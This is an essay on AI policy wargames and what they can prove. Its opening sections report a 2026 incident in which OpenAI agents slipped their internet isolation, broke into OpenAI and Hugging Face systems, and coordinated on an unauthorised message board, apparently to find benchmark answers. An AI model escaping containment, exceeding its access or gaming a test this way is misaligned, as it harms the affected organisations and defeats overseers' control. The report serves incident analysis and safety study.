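In Intelligence Rising, a cyberattack happens only if a player orders it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out one that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models under reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

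Nine months earlier, RAND had published its report on Robot Insurgency, its exercise about a worldwide attack by AI agents. Comparing the exercise with the events of July can show which of the players' difficulties arose in a real case, though the scenario was not a forecast.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 26 deaths in Los Angeles and disruption worldwide | Intrusions into Hugging Face, OpenAI and other organisations' systems |
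| Who noticed | Victims in many countries | Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16 |
| Time to identify the attacker | One week | One week after the attack ended |
| Who identified it | A briefing written by the organisers | OpenAI |
| Agents' motive | Unknown | Doing well in a test |

The matching weeks are a coincidence. RAND chose its interval to give the committee a second meeting, while the real interval depended on how quickly OpenAI investigated. OpenAI's technical report (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13 and the discovery to July 20. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the intruders. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

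The victim could detect the attack, but the evidence of who was responsible was in the attacker's records. This supports the players in the report by Smith and colleagues, who wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker quickly. But better analysis inside the government might not have been enough, because Washington would also have needed access to OpenAI's records or a company willing to come forward. A foreign lab in the same position might have kept quiet.

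The answer also did not neatly match any of the players' three main suspects, which were China, terrorists and a rogue AI. The agents were acting without permission, but they ran on the systems of a known American company that could shut them down. In that case, calling the company is more useful than locking down networks around the world or opening a back channel to Beijing. RAND's players had no such company to call because the agents in their scenario had already spread everywhere.

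The agents' motive took longer to establish than their identity. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to a benchmark test in Hugging Face's datasets, and that a Hugging Face employee thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Even with that much written evidence, investigators needed weeks to explain the agents' motive. A committee facing silent agents would probably have to act without knowing what they wanted.

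The investigation had limits that a government would also face. The three investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only July 7–13, but CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The account of most of that period comes from OpenAI itself, as does the claim that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

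Robot Insurgency begins after the attack has started, so it could not have revealed a failure of this kind. A version that began two months earlier, with a lab employee deciding whether to report odd behaviour in a test, would have come closer to what went wrong.

The public response in Washington was much slower and narrower than the measures RAND's players discussed. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. By the time the incident became a political matter, the culprit was known and the harm was limited, so nobody had to decide whether to shut down data centres or mobilise against China. The week between July 13 and July 20 is the closest real counterpart to the committee's first meeting. The reports by OpenAI and the METR team cover the agents and the company's controls, so they offer little evidence of whom officials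 suspected that week.

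## The dispute over wargames as evidence in security studies

Later events rarely show whether an exercise was right, so scholars of war have argued for more than sixty years about what such exercises can be evidence of. Most of their examples come from naval battles and nuclear crises, but their arguments also apply to exercises about AI competition, often more strongly.

### Validity and realism

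A game has *internal validity* to the extent that the factor its organisers credit for a result produced it. If one facilitator ran all the games with a treaty and another ran the rest, for example, any difference in results may come from the facilitators rather than the treaty. *External validity* is the extent to which a result holds outside the game, here in the decisions of real governments and companies. It is low if officials would respond to the treaty differently from the players.

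People who argue about external validity often ask whether a game is "realistic", which runs together three questions:

- Setting: would real decision-makers face this situation, with these options, this information and this much time?
- Players: do they know and want what the real decision-makers would?
- Stakes: does a bad choice cost the players anything?

Including a former defence secretary in one of RAND's simulated White House meetings makes the players more realistic, but the Chinese AI system in the briefing is no more likely to exist. If a lab employee played a game about whether to report odd behaviour in a test, both the setting and the role could be realistic, though nobody's job would depend on the decision.

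Some of the activity in a wargame is real rather than simulated. Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, points out in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that players who pass orders between rooms are exercising actual command and control, even if the ships are imaginary. Organisers can therefore treat observations of how orders get lost as experimental data. In another of his examples, a state emergency agency learned during a game that it had to request federal help formally and couldn't just expect it to arrive. This finding about federal procedure did not depend on the scenario being realistic.

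### Levine's objections and the replies

Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), in *Crisis games 27 years later*, reprinted their exchange of 1964 about RAND's crisis games. A Horse of Peas (2007), a blog that quotes from it, lists several of Levine's worries:

1. Players may come to think a scenario probable because they have lived through it, while the scenarios they didn't play stay vague.
2. Games combine "ersatz history", a story that departs a long way from present events, with "ersatz people", players who differ from the leaders they portray. He thought the resulting biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses.
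3. Readers will take a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion if the wording lets them.

Simple arithmetic supports the worry about probability. Suppose an AI scenario needs six things to happen, from a breakthrough at one lab to a failed summit, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Every step feels natural to the players, but the whole scenario has about a 12% chance of happening.

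Jones replied to the charge of ersatz history by suggesting that designers could start from current news and add only future equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute over Cyprus to last until 1970 or so, and both did. He didn't claim that this was a perfect way to plan future forces, but he said he could think of worse ones, such as refighting the last war.

RAND's "Day After" AI exercises use nearly the same method as Jones, since they look 12 to 18 months ahead and leave politics as it is. But this method works only if equipment is easier to predict than politics. A planner in 1964 could look up which missiles the factories were building. In an AI exercise, experts disagree most about the equipment, so Jones's method keeps the politics realistic, which is the less doubtful half of the scenario.

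Schelling defended games on different grounds. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows everything the other is planning or has decided. He argued that this separation produces misunderstanding, bargaining, dares and intimidation, which one person or a team working together cannot produce. He also thought games could show how obvious something is. Someone who hides a face in a picture can't judge how hard it is to find without showing the picture to somebody else.

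Games can show a government how outsiders read its signals, which is a better argument for AI exercises than most of those their organisers make. A government that halts a training run to signal restraint knows what it means by the halt, but only an outsider can show whether others would understand it. This takes very few games. If nine in ten foreign officials would understand the signal, the chance that three teams in a row miss it is one in a thousand, so three misses would be reason enough to choose another signal. Levine's objection that a game's history is invented matters little here, as long as the misreading is real. His objection that the players are stand-ins still applies, since Americans playing Beijing may read American signals too easily.

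Schelling's defence doesn't cover every exercise. RAND's simulated White House meetings aren't games by his definition, because the players form one committee. Rubel would probably exclude them too. He takes his definition from Peter Perla's 1990 book *The Art of Wargaming*, which requires players who represent opposing sides, and he says an event whose only data are the participants' remarks is not a true wargame. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". The RAND meetings can still be useful, but Schelling's argument that games give special insight into misperception doesn't apply to them.

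### What Rubel thinks a game can establish

Rubel counts knowledge as valid if it fits the world well enough to help solve problems. To identify which problems suit games, he uses a scale of uncertainty from John Hanley, who wrote a dissertation on wargaming. The scale starts with engineering problems whose elements are known, followed by problems with known statistics, such as where a submarine is likely to be, and then problems that depend on an opponent's free choice. It ends with problems that people understand so poorly that they can't say what the possible outcomes are. Rubel thinks games suit this last kind, and he calls the knowledge they produce there "indicative". Games can point to possibilities and likely links between cause and effect, but somebody still has to judge whether those links hold in reality.

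Much of an AI race sits at the far end of Hanley's scale. That is a good reason to run games about it, but it also means that interpreting the results takes more judgement than it would for a naval game, whose designers at least know how fast the ships sail.

Rubel recommends treating a finished game as artificial military history by establishing what happened, tracing each event to its causes and then assessing the choices. In his view, analysts can't learn about the world from the parts of a game they can't explain, because those parts reflect only the players, rules, umpires and dice. In real history, even a defeat that historians can't fully explain reflects real forces they have missed.

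For this reason he objects to dice that stand for whatever the designers left out. In a game for one of the college's courses, a small fleet smashed a larger one because a ten-sided die came up one or two five times in a row, which has about a three in ten thousand chance of happening. A player complained that he was playing "a dice game, not a capabilities game". The roll in Intelligence Rising that decides whether a team's advanced AI is safe has the same weakness, because it stands for a question that nobody knows how to model. The roll makes players feel the risk, which may be worthwhile. But if 30 of 43 games had ended in catastrophe, that number would mostly reflect the odds facilitators chose.

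He is equally wary of free adjudication. Umpires sometimes decide what situation the next move needs and then work out what events must have led to it. He argues that such games can expose faults in a plan but can't show who would win. Most AI exercises use free adjudication, so a report that "China won" describes only what happened in one group's session.

Rubel also warns against counting how often something happens across different games. A large military organisation once gave more weight to findings that recurred, but much of its data came from comments by the same senior experts, who attended game after game. He imagines two games in which several ships of a new type sink. In one, the organisers are testing the ships' defences, while in the other, the umpires sink the ships to see how the staff handles bad news. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes intervened in a similar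 way by announcing that outsiders had made a breakthrough, which let more teams deploy their systems. A count of the games in which several teams deployed would therefore partly reflect those announcements.

The warning applies less to games designed from the start to be compared, an exception Rubel makes himself. He also accepts that simple games, run many times, can yield valid statistics about command and control, so he is closer to the experimenters than his reputation as a defender of the craft might suggest.

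### Choices without stakes

A wargame cannot make its players responsible for real deaths. Rachel Tecott (2022), reviewing recent work on wargaming in *Article Review 157*, thinks it is a leap to conclude that players would behave as leaders do when the real choice involves destroyed cities and millions of deaths.

Rubel says that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in real life, for three reasons: nobody dies, no subordinate protests at being put in danger, and players who know when the game ends don't have to plan for what comes after. Organisers can't change the first, but they could add a player who commands the exposed forces and may object, and they could hide when the game will end. For example, if every turn has a one in four chance of being the last, players always face a 75% chance of having to deal with the consequences of what they have just done.

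If players lean towards aggression, restraint in a game is better evidence than attack. In the nuclear crisis game that Schneider and colleagues ran, none of the teams that were only vulnerable to a cyberattack used nuclear weapons, although nothing real was at stake. A bias towards aggression would not explain that restraint, but it could explain why every team in Intelligence Rising refused to delay a dangerous system, so a sceptic can reasonably discount that refusal.

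The bias isn't uniform, however. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both played political-military games in the early 1950s, and the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. Neither group had anything real to lose, so the absence of stakes doesn't determine the result by itself. We can't tell from this contrast whether professional training or the design of the games mattered more.

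Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, defend wargames for their *ecological validity*, the degree to which behaviour in a test resembles behaviour in the real world. According to Tecott, they argue that games immerse people more than other methods do, that expert players resemble real decision-makers more than typical survey samples do, and that players interact as officials would and face the consequences of their decisions. Tecott replies that a game can be more realistic than a survey without being realistic enough.

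The evidence so far doesn't show how closely wargames match real decisions. Reddie and Goldblum's survey and wargame produced different results on small nuclear weapons, but without real decisions to compare, nobody can tell which came closer to what presidents would do. Averch and Lavin tried to make such a comparison at RAND in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964), which compared decisions and escalation in three manual games with those in real crises.

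Unlike games, archives record what leaders did when the stakes were real, but they cover only situations that arose. Tecott advises avoiding games where good real-world data exist and using them where such data are scarce. They are clearly scarce for a race to AGI. Defenders' claim that games reveal players' *reasoning* is less certain, because a player who explains a move to colleagues may be justifying it after the fact. The claim that games reveal *options* is safer, because a proposal to attack a company's headquarters to enforce a treaty identifies an option whatever the player's motives were.

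### Free play and control

Organisers want players to be free to surprise them and also want to know what caused the result, but these aims conflict. Suppose each of four teams chooses two actions from ten plausible ones. Each team has 45 possible pairs, so there are about 4.1 million possible combinations in a single turn. By the third turn, no two groups are in the same situation. If the organisers then announce a treaty in half the games, each group hears the news in different circumstances. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair on average, but the differences between games can hide all but the largest effects.

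An experimenter can give every group the same situation, a fixed menu of options and no opponent, so that any difference in behaviour can only come from the treaty or from chance. But the players then can't propose anything outside the menu, and they don't have to live with a rival's response. Tecott reports the same trade-off from Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, who find that making a game more immersive can make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor.

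The demand for control is older than the recent wave of experiments. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, describe a RAND crisis game designed so that the organisers could record play, change key variables and "rerun" it. Critics today blame the lack of control more on habit than on difficulty. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, write that the "guild-like communities" around wargames, along with the immersive nature of the games, have often resisted advances in social science. Rubel, by contrast, wanted a guild. He complained that amateurs and con artists could sell worthless games to sponsors who could not tell, and he hoped that a professional society with a refereed journal would set standards.

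In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) doubt that the most absorbing kind of game can be fully controlled. They say that a role-play with many people in one room is difficult to repeat and impossible to replicate in the way a computer simulation can be. It is also difficult to record why things happened, or to go back and try a different decision. They propose using role-plays to give leaders experience of other people under pressure, board games with visible rules to let players inspect and change the model, and computer games to allow easy repetition.

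A designer can also run a free game first and then a controlled experiment based on it. For example, the organisers could describe the point in the free game at which Alphabet had to decide whether to break the Singapore Agreement, give that description to 40 new teams, and tell half of them that inspectors will visit. The original players would have invented the situation, and comparing the two halves would isolate the effect of expecting inspectors. But the new teams wouldn't have spent hours negotiating the treaty, and that history may be why a real signatory would hesitate to break it.

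Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to use games to explain outcomes, not to predict them. Tecott sees a tension in this advice. She argues that if a game reveals why people attack, it should also improve predictions of when they will, at least as probabilities. She is right about a repeated experiment, but the caution against prediction still applies to a single free game, because the explanation itself is uncertain.

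### When designers write in their conclusions

All models have assumptions, so the designers' influence is damaging only when it builds in the game's main finding. Rubel saw this happen at the Naval War College in 2000. In the scenario, the American side was on the brink of war and had to decide fast or suffer terrible losses. The game's directors pressed for a quick decision from the few experts on the control staff who played the national leadership, and these experts approved aggressive action. The commanders struck first and won easily, and the post-game assessment praised fast, networked command. Real leaders might have hesitated for days, which would have removed the advantage.

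Omissions can have the same effect. Perla and McGrady use the term "sanitary fantasy" for a game in which nobody misbehaves and nothing embarrassing goes wrong. Their example is a game about the Iraq war that left out anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which damaged America's standing in the Arab world. This criticism does not apply to Intelligence Rising, whose companies frequently lie. The single-committee exercises are more open to it, because in RAND's published accounts the officials disagree in good faith, and none of them leaks the briefing or hides a mistake to keep a job.

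Defenders can reply that a designer who states an assumption lets others reject it. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, stress that organisers should explain the reasons for their assumptions and what follows from them, both to players and to anyone who draws lessons later. The reply is fair, but readers can't tell from a list of assumptions which ones decided the outcome. Tecott adds that adjudicators work under time pressure, out of sight and with goals of their own, and sometimes steer a game where they want without acknowledging it.

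### What is harder about AI

*Crisis Games and RAND* explains why Cold War crises suited gaming. Two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, events moved quickly, and the stakes were high enough for top leaders to take over decisions from the bureaucracy. The confrontation was also so new that theorists thought older conflicts were a poor guide to it. AI competition is new too, but companies matter in it as well as states, and much of it consists of slow decisions about hiring, spending and security that do not reach a president.

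Calibration is a bigger difficulty. Averch and Lavin could compare their games with real crises, and naval designers can check a table of missile hits against test firings. But nobody has seen one country approach AGI while another watched. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can help check estimates of how quickly people identify a rogue agent, but they can't show how much research a stolen model would save a thief or whether a country that was behind would go to war.

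Unless designers test their assumptions about the technology, those assumptions determine a wargame's result. Some researchers expect AI that outperforms people at most work within a few years, and others expect it to take decades. Choosing one view affects the outcome, because the pace determines whether treaties have time to form. The best protection is to run the same game at two or three speeds of AI progress and to trust mainly the findings that appear at every speed. For example, if government players neglect audits whether AGI is two years away or 15, that finding doesn't depend on who is right about timing.

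Agreement between organisers can also mislead. Several groups have built exercises on the AI 2027 scenario, including the animal campaigners in Warsaw. If they all reported that governments react too late, that would be partly because they shared a timeline, just as Rubel's military organisation kept hearing the same findings because the same guests kept returning.

Many organisers, including those of Intelligence Rising, also want to raise awareness. Tecott notes that someone who wants players to leave with a healthier fear of escalation might make very different choices from someone who wants to measure what causes escalation. A teacher can reasonably choose a scenario in which things go wrong, because a calm one would waste the students' time, but a researcher who did the same would be deciding part of the result in advance.

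Rubel thought sponsors were almost never objective about their own games, and that contractors hoping for more work were little better. He wanted disinterested sponsors, or at least disinterested analysts who could not be fired for unwelcome results. The organiser of an AI wargame could follow his advice at little expense by giving the recordings to an analyst who expects slow AI progress and publishing the analyst's account beside the official one. Readers would have much more reason to believe the points on which the two accounts agreed.

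### Changing minds

Perla and McGrady make the boldest claim for wargames, that playing them can transform people "for good or ill". On their account, readers of fiction briefly believe the story and then sort fact from invention, but this sorting is weaker when they don't have to act. Players have to act inside the story and think as if it were real to stay in role, so they suspend disbelief more deeply than readers do. Perla and McGrady call this "story-living".

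Their laboratory evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who had read a plain one. This suggests that a story can make people briefly less sure of a fact they know, but it doesn't show that an afternoon of role-play changes anyone's policy.

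Their political example is President Clinton, who read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about a biological attack. The White House ran a wargame on bioterrorism in March 1998, and on April 10 Clinton held a special cabinet meeting on the subject, then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The novel, the game and the official briefings all came before the request, so nobody can say how much the game contributed. Clinton also asked intelligence experts whether the book was credible, which players of AI games could do with their scenarios.

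Studies of players are more systematic but measure narrower outcomes. Rosen and Kerr (2024), in *Wargaming Preferences*, found that playing a game called War at Sea changed the tastes of students at the Naval War College, making them more likely to want to learn through wargames. CSER's before-and-after surveys of Intelligence Rising players can't separate the effect of playing from the effect of spending four hours hearing about AI. Players may also give the answers their hosts seem to want. A fairer study would randomly assign volunteers either to play or to read and discuss the same scenario, then question both groups six months later.

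Even a large and lasting effect on players' beliefs would not be evidence of whether the scenario was true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company will build AGI within two years, plays a game in which one does, and leaves thinking the chance is 30%. The organisers would have run the same scenario whether the real chance was 1% or 60%, so the event in the game is no evidence either way and the official should still say 10%. New facts or arguments in the briefing could justify a change, but reading them at home would justify the same change. The official could learn other things from playing, such as how little the committee knew about shutting down a data centre.

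The clearest warning is Dark Winter, an exercise in June 2001 in which a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins and the think tank CSIS simulated a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. If the figure were three, the third round of infections from one patient would number 27 instead of 1,000. With ten, almost nothing the players did could have stopped the outbreak. Nunn told Congress about the "simulated shock, stress, and horror", and said he had "determined from our wargame that public health has become a national security issue". Levine had warned against this kind of reading in 1964. Nunn's conclusion may well have been right, but the players' despair came largely from a number the designers had chosen. The designers recognised the dilemma, since too low a rate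 could have falsely reassured people. Other exercises then applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to different diseases.

Accurate games don't necessarily persuade, either. The Sigma games of the 1960s repeatedly predicted that bombing would lead to a quagmire in Vietnam, but War on the Rocks reports little evidence that they changed the main American decisions. The audience can observe whether a game is convincing, but not whether it is accurate.

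Perla and McGrady would answer that games should make leaders feel the consequences of unlikely events, whatever their probability. This has some merit. If a precaution costs 10 and halves a loss of 100, it is worth buying only when the chance of the disaster is above 20%. If playing convinces an official that the loss would be 400, the threshold falls to 5%. But the game's designers chose the size of the loss as well as the event, so the official has reason to check that figure, just as Clinton had reason to check the novel.

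Organisers could test whether a game informs players or merely persuades them by giving half of the groups a version in which AGI arrives in one year and the other half a version in which it takes ten. Each player would estimate, before and after play, when AGI will actually arrive. If the estimates moved towards the version people had played, the game would be changing their beliefs without giving them a reason to change.
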